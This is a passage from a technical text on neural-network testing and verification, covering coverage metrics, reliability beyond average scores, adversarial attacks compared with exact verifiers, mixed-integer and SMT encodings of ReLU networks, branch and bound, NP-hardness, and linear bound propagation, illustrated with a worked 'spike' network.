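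Even complete coverage of activation patterns can miss a fault. Apart from the point (0, 0), inputs in Bollig's square produce only three patterns. The tests (3, 2), (4, 9) and (5, 0) cover all three and give outputs of 3.049, 9.026 and 5.462, well within the limit. The network still fails at (10, 0), which has the same pattern as (5, 0) but larger values in the ReLUs that are on. Coverage doesn't measure how large a value is once it passes the threshold.

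In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage leads to better tests. They modified existing attacks so that the resulting inputs activated more neurons, and found that higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a different way to choose tests, also holds that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective. Testers can still use coverage to find parts of a network they have neglected, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

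### What an average score hides

Most published test results are averages, such as the share of questions that a model answers correctly on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well such averages indicate reliability. They gave 18 language models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in families of four, each with an original and three variants that changed the names, word order or layout but not the task. Each model answered every question six times. From these results, the team estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

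The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Models with small differences in average accuracy also differed widely in reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on complete families (92.4% against 63.0%). Refusals, which counted as failures, account for 4.4 points of the 29.4-point gap.

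An average cannot show this because it doesn't include how the failures are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been independent, its single-answer score of 97.8% would have given it only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. An image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer every time, so only the variants matter.

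When even one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with exactly one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A tester who tried only the other three questions would have seen very few errors.

These figures don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it. The questions are therefore not a random sample, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply. Even if the questions were independent tests drawn from ordinary use, sixteen correct answers would only rule out failure rates above 17%.

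### Tests against exact answers

Researchers need to know the right answer to measure how much an attack misses, and a verifier can provide it for small networks. The two clearest experiments of this kind are several years old. Both used networks that classify handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Carlini and colleagues compared the changes an attack found with the smallest changes that would fool the network. Their network had only 72 hidden neurons. They took ten images and, for each of the nine wrong digits, used an attack to look for the smallest change that would make the network read the image as that digit. The attack, designed by Carlini and Wagner, follows gradients, as PGD does, but tries to keep the change small instead of staying within a fixed limit. The team then used a verifier called Reluplex to check whether any smaller change would work, and narrowed the range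 of possible sizes until they knew the size of the smallest change to within 0.001.

Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the attack's largest pixel change averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Measured case by case, the minimum was about 12% smaller than what the attack had found, though in many cases the difference was 30% or 40%. The gradient initially led away from the best answer and towards a worse one, which is also why the search stops at (0, 10) in Bollig's network. Taking random steps before the search didn't help much.

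The team also tested an adversarially trained copy of the network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the true minimum rose on average from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have shown a rise from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Testing therefore gave a nearly correct estimate of the improvement, although it overstated the robustness of both networks. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the minimum.

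An error of 12% matters most when the required limit lies between the estimated minimum and the true one. For example, if a network must withstand changes of up to 0.04 and the smallest adversarial change an attack finds is 0.042, the network appears to pass, even though it fails if the true minimum is 0.038. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017, usually cited as 2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often this happens. For several classifiers, their verifier checked every test image and either found an adversarial example within the limit or proved that there was none. They compared these results with those of PGD.

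The table shows four networks with the same architecture and training method, each trained to withstand changes up to the limit in the first column. The last column is calculated from the others and counts only images that the network classified correctly at first but would misclassify after some allowed change.

| Largest change to any pixel | Wrong with no change | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under the worst allowed change | Breakable images that PGD missed |
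|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD's error rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate at the smallest limit, but almost ten points too low at the largest. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD, given one random starting point per image, nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. It succeeded much less often when the smallest effective change was close to the limit, probably because only a small part of the allowed range then leads to a failure. More starting points would have caught some of the missed images. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network whose failures lie just inside the limit, so that it appears robust under attack.

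For one network, the verifier ran out of time on many images and could only place the true error rate between 14.36% and 30.81%. PGD had found an error rate of 11.51%. The verifier also depended on a commercial solver. With GLPK, a free solver, it found adversarial examples for 3.50% of images on the first network in the table, fewer than PGD did.

Recent papers more often compare attacks with a verifier's approximate limits than with exact answers. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) did this for three image classifiers, averaging over 90 cases for each. Its new verifier came much closer to PGD's results than older ones had, so much of the earlier gap must have come from the older verifiers' loose limits rather than from failures PGD missed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) similarly reports that complete verifiers often find networks trained against PGD to be robust, while common incomplete verifiers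 fail to certify some of the same images. Neither result shows how many failures a modern attack misses.

### When testing comes close

PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the breakable images across four networks of the same design, so a tester can't correct an attack's results by a standard amount. But a tester can often find out how far off the results might be without computing the exact error rate. An attack gives a lower limit on the error rate and a fast, incomplete verifier gives an upper limit, so if the two are close, both are close to the true rate.

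For the first network in the table, PGD showed that at least 4.11% of images were breakable or already wrong, and an earlier incomplete verifier had proved that at most 5.82% were. This left 171 of the 10,000 images undecided. Tjeng's exact verifier found that 27 of these were breakable and 144 were safe. For the last network, the two bounds were 39.22% and 62.49%, which left 2,327 images undecided. Of these, 976 turned out to be breakable, but there was no way to tell which ones from the attack's results.

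When a network is too large for any verifier to give a useful upper limit, the tester has only the attack's result. Any failure the attack finds is certain, because anyone can run the network on that input and see it fail. If the attack finds none, the tester cannot tell whether the network is robust or the attack missed a failure.

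## Checking a network with a solver

Even if an attack finds no input that makes the network fail, one may still exist. A solver can determine whether one does, because it reasons about all the allowed inputs together instead of running the network on some of them.

A network with one input and three ReLUs shows what this adds to testing:

f(x) = max(0, 1000x − 300) − 2 · max(0, 1000x − 301) + max(0, 1000x − 302)

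For x between 0 and 1, the output is 0 except in a narrow spike, where it rises from x = 0.300 to reach 1 at x = 0.301 and falls back to 0 by x = 0.302. Suppose the output must never exceed 0.5. It does so only between 0.3005 and 0.3015, an interval 0.001 wide, so 1,000 tests at random points miss the violation about 37% of the time. Gradients don't help much, because the gradient is zero outside the spike and a search that starts there has no direction to follow. If 1,000 gradient searches start at random points, there is about a 14% chance that they all start outside the spike.

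### Turning a network into constraints

To use a solver, an engineer describes the network as a list of constraints on unknown numbers. For the spike network, the unknowns are the input x, the sum z that enters each ReLU, and the value y that leaves it. The weighted sums become linear equations:

z₁ = 1000x − 300, z₂ = 1000x − 301, z₃ = 1000x − 302

output = y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃

Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases: z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The precondition adds the constraint 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

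The last step is to negate the property. The engineer wants to know whether the output always stays at or below 0.5, so the final constraint is output > 0.5. Any solution to the full list of constraints gives an allowed input that violates the property, along with every intermediate value. If the list has no solution, no such input exists, which proves the property.

Only four of the eight on/off combinations of the three ReLUs are possible here. For instance, the second ReLU cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both above 0.301 and below 0.300. Within each possible combination the network is linear, so finding the highest output is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

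| ReLUs that are on | Range of x | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.300 to 0.301 | 1000x − 300 | 1 |
| First and second | 0.301 to 0.302 | 302 − 1000x | 1 |
| All three | 0.302 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four linear programs therefore find the counterexample x = 0.301. They also prove that the output never exceeds 1, which no number of tests could do. If the spike were a million times narrower, testing would have almost no chance of finding it, but the solver would still have only four patterns to check.

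The translation is mechanical, and Albarghouthi notes that the formula grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. For ReLUs the translation is exact, so the constraints have a solution if and only if the network has a counterexample. Bollig shows that this makes the verification of ReLU networks decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right answer. The result covers every property built from linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

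Some solvers do not accept "either/or" constraints. Mixed-integer programming, which industry uses for scheduling and planning, requires a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, but it allows some unknowns to be restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use this to encode a ReLU. They first find limits l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input, with l below zero and u above it. They then add an unknown a that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

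y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ ua

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, which means the ReLU is off. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0, which means the ReLU is on. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect, as long as l and u are true limits. If u is too low, the encoding leaves out inputs that the real network accepts, and the solver might "prove" something false.

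For the first ReLU of the spike network, l is −300 and u is 700. If z cannot change sign between l and u, the ReLU is always on or always off, and the encoding needs no variable a for it. In Bollig's untidy network, the first ReLU never receives a negative sum when both inputs lie between 0 and 10, so only the other two ReLUs need a variable a.

### How solvers search

Trying every pattern works for three ReLUs but not for 300. Solvers avoid most of this work by ruling out many patterns at once, and they do this in two main ways.

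One comes from SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several statements to be true or false. Leofante and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Pick a statement and guess whether it is true.
2. Work out everything that follows. If a clause has only one remaining way to hold, that choice is forced.
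3. If this leads to a contradiction, trace it back to the guesses that caused it, and add a new clause that forbids that combination.
4. Undo the guesses responsible and continue, until every clause holds or no possibilities are left.

The new clauses let the solver learn from failure, since the same bad combination could otherwise come up again in millions of places.

A SAT solver has no built-in arithmetic. It can handle binarised networks, in which most numbers are reduced to a single bit, but an ordinary network needs an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. This combines a SAT solver with a second program that handles, in this case, linear inequalities. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a statement that is either true or false, and proposes which ones are true. The second program, often based on George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method, checks whether any real numbers satisfy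 that proposal.

Suppose an SMT solver has to prove that the spike network's output never exceeds 1. It might first assume that the second ReLU is on and the first is off. The arithmetic program finds that x would have to be above 0.301 and below 0.300, and reports the contradiction. The solver learns that if the second ReLU is on, the first must be too. This eliminates two patterns, because the contradiction holds whether the third ReLU is on or off. In the same way, the solver can learn that if the third ReLU is on, so is the second. These two clauses remove all four impossible patterns. None of the remaining four can give an output above 1, so the proof is complete.

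*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes NeuralSAT, a verifier built on this design. Each of its statements specifies whether a neuron is on or off. A component written for neural networks checks each partial guess using linear programs and faster approximations, so the solver can often reject a guess long before it has assigned a state to every neuron.

The other way to rule out patterns, branch and bound, is how mixed-integer solvers work. The solver starts by ignoring the requirement that each a be 0 or 1, and allows any value in between. This relaxation turns the whole network into one linear program. It also adds false solutions, because a ReLU may now be partly on. With the best choice of a, the value of y can be as high as

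u(z − l) / (u − l)

The highest output of the relaxed network is still a correct upper limit for the original, since the relaxed solutions include every computation the original can perform. If the limit is low enough, the solver has proved the property. If not, it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, and computes a limit for each. It drops any case whose limit is low enough and keeps splitting the rest.

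For the spike network, the relaxed limit is 420.8, even though the true maximum is 1. The first and third ReLUs have very wide ranges, so at x = 0.301 the relaxation allows each to output about 210, when their real values are 1 and 0. The relaxed network also peaks at x = 0.301, and a solver that runs the real network there gets an output of 1, so it finds a counterexample to the limit of 0.5 before any splitting.

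Proving the limit of 1 takes one split, on the second ReLU:

- If it is off, x is at most 0.301. The third ReLU must then be off too, and the first can receive at most 1. With these new ranges, the relaxed limit falls from 420.8 to 1.
- If it is on, x is at least 0.301. The first ReLU must then be on, and the relaxed limit is again 1.

The proof needs only three linear programs, including the one before the split, and the solver never has to determine whether the remaining ReLU in each case is on or off. Most of the improvement comes from recalculating l and u after the split. With the old ranges, the limit for the first case would have stayed at 420.8.

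The same method can prove the limit of 11 for Bollig's network. Adding up the separate maximum of each ReLU gave an upper bound of 20.825. The relaxation lowers this to 15.06 because it requires all three ReLUs to share the same input. Splitting on the third ReLU then gives bounds of 10.853 when it is on and 10.06 when it is off, both below 11, so the limit holds.

A tighter relaxation means fewer splits. Tjeng and colleagues point out that their four inequalities are as tight as possible when only the range of z is known. But z is a weighted sum, and the solver also has the range of each term. For example, if y = max(0, p + q − 1) and p and q both lie between 0 and 1, then y is 0 at p = 1 and q = 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5. Adding the inequalities y ≤ p and y ≤ q removes the error.

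*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) derives all such inequalities for a single ReLU. Their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method adds them only as the solver needs them. On small problems with handwritten digits, this was seven times faster than the default settings of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. Although the inequalities describe each individual ReLU perfectly, the relaxation can still be loose for the network as a whole.

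### Three kinds of property

When Leofante and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018, they found that researchers had used solvers to check three kinds of property.

An invariance property requires the outputs to meet a postcondition whenever the inputs meet a precondition. Local robustness and a fixed limit on the output are both examples. The survey calls an invariance property global if it covers the network's whole input domain and local if it covers only a region, such as the inputs close to one photograph.

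To check invertibility, an engineer describes an output and asks whether any allowed input produces it. For the spike network, x = 0.3007 and x = 0.3013 both give an output of 0.7, and no input gives an output of 2. In this kind of check, a solution can be the desired result. The survey suggests that engineers could also use such checks for debugging, by showing that a network can never produce a certain output.

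The survey's formula for invertibility does not quite match this description. It reads:

for all y, there exists x such that (post(y) and y = f(x)) implies pre(x)

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so any x that does not produce y satisfies the formula. Taken literally, the formula therefore holds for every network whose output is not constant. The survey's explanation suggests that the intended formula was "for all y, post(y) implies that there exists x such that pre(x) and y = f(x)".

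Two networks are equivalent if they agree on every allowed input, either exactly or within a set tolerance. To check this, the engineer writes the constraints for both networks, gives them the same input, and has the solver search for an input where they disagree. For example, a company might want to replace the spike network with a simpler one that always outputs 0. The two agree on 99.8% of the inputs, so a random test would probably miss the difference, but a solver would find that they disagree by 1 at x = 0.301.

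Invariance and equivalence suit solvers because a single input is enough to disprove either property. Searching for an input that produces one particular output is just as simple. Full invertibility is harder because every output in a set must have a suitable input, and a single search cannot establish that. Bollig's result means an algorithm can still decide full invertibility for ReLU networks. In 2018 nearly all the research was about invariance. The survey's table lists two papers on invertibility and one on equivalence.

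### The first automated verifier

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, checked an invariance property of a network for an industrial robot arm. The network took the angles of the arm's six joints and predicted the position of its tip along one axis. It had only three hidden neurons. The 141 training examples all came from a region where the position was between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, so a prediction outside that range would be wrong and possibly dangerous.

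The neurons used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rather than ReLU. Its graph is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and linear constraints cannot describe it exactly. Pulina and Tacchella cut the horizontal axis into slices of width p and covered the curve with a box in each slice. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 within a slice. In the simplified network, a neuron could output any value in the box for the slice containing its input. The simplified network therefore had every behaviour of the real one, plus some that the real one lacked.

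Their tool, NeVer, ran the following loop:

1. Ask a solver called HySAT whether the simplified network can leave the permitted range.
2. If it cannot, the real network cannot either, and the property is proved.
3. If it can, take the input region that HySAT returns and run the real network at its midpoint. If the output is outside the range, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise the boxes were too coarse and the counterexample is spurious. Divide p by 1.1 and start again.

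The tool began with p = 0.5. Pulina and Tacchella tried several ranges to find the narrowest one that they could guarantee.

| Permitted range (metres) | Result | Rounds | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.350 to 0.350 | Counterexample | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.450 to 0.450 | Counterexample | 9 | 3.15 |
| −0.550 to 0.550 | Counterexample | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | Proved | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.600 to 0.600 | Proved | 1 | 0.79 |
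| −0.650 to 0.650 | Proved | 1 | 0.80 |

Ordinary testing had made this network look much more accurate. Pulina and Tacchella had trained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one example and testing on it. The typical error was 2.4 centimetres and the worst was 12.3. Yet the solver found inputs where the prediction was more than 20 centimetres outside the intended range. At one input the solver flagged, the network predicted 48.4 centimetres, while the true position, according to a simulator, was 17.

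The table also shows how many rounds each range took. The two widest ranges took one round each. The others took between 8 and 12, and the two closest to the network's true maximum took the most, because only fine boxes could separate real failures from spurious ones there. Finer boxes take the solver much longer. On a network with three hidden neurons and the easy range of 0.65 metres either way, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

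The experiment therefore showed that automated verification was possible and could find errors that testing had missed, but it did not show that verification could be useful for networks of realistic size. Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to retrain the network.

### How hard the problem is

ReLUs don't need boxes, because the constraints describe them exactly. The number of patterns is still a problem, and there is strong evidence that no solver can always avoid it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete.

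A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for solving it could be used to solve them all quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The argument is that a verifier can be made to solve 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their opposites, such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a network:

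1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The opposite of x is 1 − x.
2. Each clause becomes one ReLU. If the three terms are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
3. The output adds up the results. With m clauses, it equals m only if every clause holds.

A verifier then tries to prove that the output is always below m. Any counterexample it finds is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof means the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

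This leaves one gap, because a network's inputs can be fractions. If every input is 1/2, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause appears to hold. Katz and colleagues added extra ReLUs that were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these ReLUs accept every value between 0 and 1, including 1/2, so the original proof fails. Their replacement computes

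max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

and requires the result to be 0, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a proposed solution is quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that, when counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern. Once the pattern is known, a single linear program either finds a counterexample or shows that the pattern contains none. The 2017 paper's conclusion was correct, and Sälzer and Lange say they had no reason to doubt it.

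Researchers have since looked for simpler networks that are always easy to verify, mostly without success. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that narrow layers do not make verification easy either, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with only four neurons per layer, if they can have many layers.

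According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact verification stays hard even after random noise has altered every weight and bias. This weakens another hope, that the hard cases depend on perfectly arranged weights that training would never produce. But the noise is added to networks designed to be hard to verify, so the result still doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify.

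### What hardness does and does not imply

NP-completeness means that any sound and complete verifier will probably be extremely slow on some networks, and that faster computers will not change this. But it is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how common those networks are. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check hardware designs, even though SAT is also NP-complete.

The number of weights is also a poor guide to the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs is fixed, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The difficulty depends mostly on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the precondition. Twenty undecided ReLUs have at most about a million on/off patterns, and 40 have at most about a trillion. A narrower precondition can leave far fewer undecided, which is one reason local robustness is easier to verify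 than a global property. In the spike network, for example, if x must be at least 0.4, all three ReLUs are always on and a single linear program is enough.

Many patterns are also impossible. With one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches at no more than one point on the line, so n ReLUs produce at most n + 1 patterns instead of 2ⁿ. Larger networks don't have such a simple limit, but Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many ReLUs during a search, which cut the number of possibilities at least tenfold. They proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, including that a network never signals to the pilot that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

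The result applies to any method of deciding whether a counterexample exists, so it is not a reason to prefer testing or reading to a solver. Testing is fast only because it doesn't have to find every failure. A testing method that always found a counterexample when there was one, and could tell when to stop, would also solve 3-SAT.

Proving a property is also harder because, while a counterexample is quick to check, there may be no equally short evidence that none exists. A solver's proof can consist of millions of cases that no person will read.

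Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential running time by replacing branch and bound with a relaxation that takes only polynomial time (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). On the spike network, stopping after the first relaxation would give an upper limit of 420.8 on the output, which proves that the output stays below 500 but not that it never exceeds 1.

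## Do general-purpose solvers work on networks without changes?

The 2018 claim that automated reasoning tools work on networks "out of the box" can be read to mean that an unchanged general-purpose solver is enough. A complete solver that accepts a ReLU network's constraints will eventually reach the right answer, so the open question is how long it takes.

Leofante and colleagues themselves doubted that the claim held for large networks. They noted that image classifiers such as AlexNet have millions of weights, which makes the search space too large for off-the-shelf tools. Researchers had responded either by using general-purpose tools for less demanding tasks or by building specialized ones. In their suggestions for future work, Leofante and colleagues wrote that general-purpose tools running on ordinary hardware were unlikely to be able to verify modern deep networks. The claim could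 still hold for small networks, and several groups have tested it on them directly.

### Unmodified tools on small networks

The earliest tests came soon after the robot-arm experiment, when Pulina and Tacchella gave encoded networks to the leading SMT solvers of the time (*Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, 2011). They found the problems hard enough to limit what anyone could verify in practice. In a longer evaluation, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012), they described networks as "an outstanding challenge" for these solvers. By 2017, according to Katz and colleagues, even tools made for the purpose had verified only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

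Katz and colleagues then tried general solvers on a more realistic problem. They used the 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that made up a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and scores the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues report that verifying such networks was beyond existing SMT solvers and linear-programming tools. The 2ⁿ combinations of on and off were too many for SMT solvers in practice as well as in theory, and the team saw a similar problem when they encoded the networks for mixed-integer programming.

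Mixed-integer solvers have done better elsewhere. Tjeng and colleagues used an unmodified commercial solver and got exact answers for thousands of images of handwritten digits. But they first computed limits on the input of every ReLU, a step specific to neural networks, and each question concerned only small changes to one image. Both reduced the number of ReLUs the solver had to decide.

The largest test of unchanged tools treats a network as an ordinary computer program. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) wrote 912 short programs in the C language for *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Some contain a single activation function or layer, and others contain a whole network with up to 170,000 weights. Each program comes with a property that the team already knew to be true or false, and about half of the properties are false.

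They ran eight software verifiers that regularly enter an annual competition for checking C programs. They kept the settings each tool's developers had chosen for the 2024 competition, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. For the rest, it ran out of time or memory, or stopped without an answer.

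| Type of program | Number | Average share answered correctly | Average share answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a limited rate of change | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logic puzzles | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
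| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The averages hide large differences between tools. CBMC answered 371 programs correctly, more than twice as many as any other verifier, and gave all 80 correct answers for the controllers. But it raised 121 false alarms, so 28% of the violations it reported did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty networks safe, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

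ESBMC answered 162 programs correctly and none incorrectly, so Manino and colleagues used it to find the size at which verification stops working. It solved 16 of the 108 problems on networks with a limited rate of change, and 10 of those 16 were on the smallest networks, whose layers have four neurons. On networks with wider layers, it found some counterexamples but completed no proofs. It solved all 12 logic puzzles with five variables and four of those with eight, but none of the larger ones, which had up to 144. It solved only 6 of the 96 problems about polynomials.

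Part of the difficulty is specific to software. These verifiers reason about the rounding of every number, which most neural network verifiers ignore, and many do not fully support C's mathematical functions. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for those functions, two tools stopped raising most of their false alarms but produced almost no additional correct answers. Missing functions also can't explain the failures on ReLU networks, which don't need them.

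The tools also may not improve enough on their own. Manino and colleagues also ran ESBMC's competition versions from other years. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but only 114 correct ones.

Two comparisons suggest how much specialisation matters. Manino and colleagues took the controllers and density estimators from VNN-COMP 2022, and relied on the neural network verifiers that competed there for the "safe" verdicts. So specialised tools had already settled problems on which the eight software verifiers averaged 3% and 0%. Manino also contributed 100 logic puzzles, with between 2 and 100 variables, to VNN-COMP 2026. Four of the specialised verifiers solved them all, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle. These puzzles differed from the ones given to the software verifiers, and the specialised tools could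 use graphics processors and did not have to account for rounding. But those differences alone are unlikely to explain the jump from eight variables to 100.

### Postponing the choice between on and off

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, makes one addition to simplex, a general method for solving linear equations with upper and lower limits on the variables. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the limits, then repairs one variable at a time until every limit holds or no repair is possible.

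Reluplex treats ReLUs in the same way. Each ReLU has two variables, its input z and its output y, and the solver may temporarily give them values that do not match. Suppose it is looking for an input that makes the spike network output at least 0.6. The search might go as follows:

1. The solver starts at x = 0, so z₁ = −300, z₂ = −301 and z₃ = −302. It sets y₁ = 0.6 and y₂ = y₃ = 0. The linear equations all hold, and the output is 0.6.
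2. The first ReLU is wrong, because an input of −300 should give 0. Lowering y₁ to 0 would make the output too small, so the solver raises z₁ to 0.6 instead. Since z₁ = 1000x − 300, x becomes 0.3006.
3. Now z₂ = −0.4 and z₃ = −1.4, so the other two ReLUs should output 0, and they do. Every constraint holds, and x = 0.3006 is a counterexample.

The solver never had to handle the on and off cases of any ReLU separately. Reluplex splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs like these don't settle the question. For example, it would still need a split to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

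*DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to check robustness, describes Reluplex as eager with the linear constraints and lazy with the activation functions, which lets it ignore many of the ReLUs. A standard SMT solver can't do this because the translation has already turned each ReLU into an "or" between two cases. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the solver could postpone splitting into cases once its language included the ReLU as a basic term.

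With this change, Katz and colleagues could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods allowed. Besides the collision properties, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the advisory. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

### Replacing the solver with multiplication

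Reluplex still relies on simplex, which becomes slow when a network has many thousands of neurons. Most of today's leading verifiers avoid solving linear programs wherever they can, and instead calculate limits on the output by passing bounds through the network one layer at a time.

The simplest bounds are intervals. For the spike network with x between 0 and 1, the three ReLUs can output at most 700, 699 and 698, and each can output 0. The output is y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃, so its interval runs from −2 × 699 = −1398 to 700 + 698 = 1398. The interval is so wide because the calculation ignores that all three ReLUs depend on the same x. The calculation behind the limit of 20.825 for Bollig's network ignored the same kind of dependence.

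Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Instead of two numbers, it gives each neuron two straight lines, one that is never below the neuron's value and one that is never above it. For a ReLU that could be on or off, the upper line comes from the relaxation used in mixed-integer programming:

y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This line and the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z enclose a triangle on a graph of y against z, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. Bound propagation keeps the top edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, y ≥ sz, where the slope s can be any number between 0 and 1. Because there is now only one line on each side, the verifier can substitute one layer's formula into the next without a solver.

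For the first and third ReLUs of the spike network, the upper lines simplify to y₁ ≤ 700x and y₃ ≤ 698x. The second ReLU counts negatively towards the output, so an upper limit on the output needs its lower line, y₂ ≥ s(1000x − 301). Substituting all three gives

output ≤ 700x + 698x − 2s(1000x − 301) = (1398 − 2000s)x + 602s

The quality of the limit depends on the slope. With s = 0, the formula is highest at x = 1, where it gives 1398, no better than intervals. With s = 1, it is highest at x = 0, where it gives 602. With s = 0.699, the x terms cancel and the limit is 420.8 for every x, which matches the linear program's result. α-CROWN, where α stands for the adjustable slopes, improves the slopes with the same gradient methods that train networks.

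When every ReLU is always on or always off, the lines are exact. For x between 0.302 and 1, all three ReLUs are on, and substitution gives

output = (1000x − 300) − 2(1000x − 301) + (1000x − 302) = 0

One calculation therefore proves that the output is exactly 0 on this whole range. Plain intervals on the same range would only show that the output lies between −1396 and 1396.

Elsewhere the verifier has to split the problem, as a mixed-integer solver does. If it divides the range of x at 0.301, the point where the second ReLU switches on, the limit falls to 1 on both sides. This is the same branch-and-bound proof as before, but computing each limit now takes a few multiplications instead of a linear program.

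| Method, for x between 0 and 1 | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1398 |
| Linear bounds with s = 1 | 602 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | 420.8 |
| Linear program | 420.8 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 1 |

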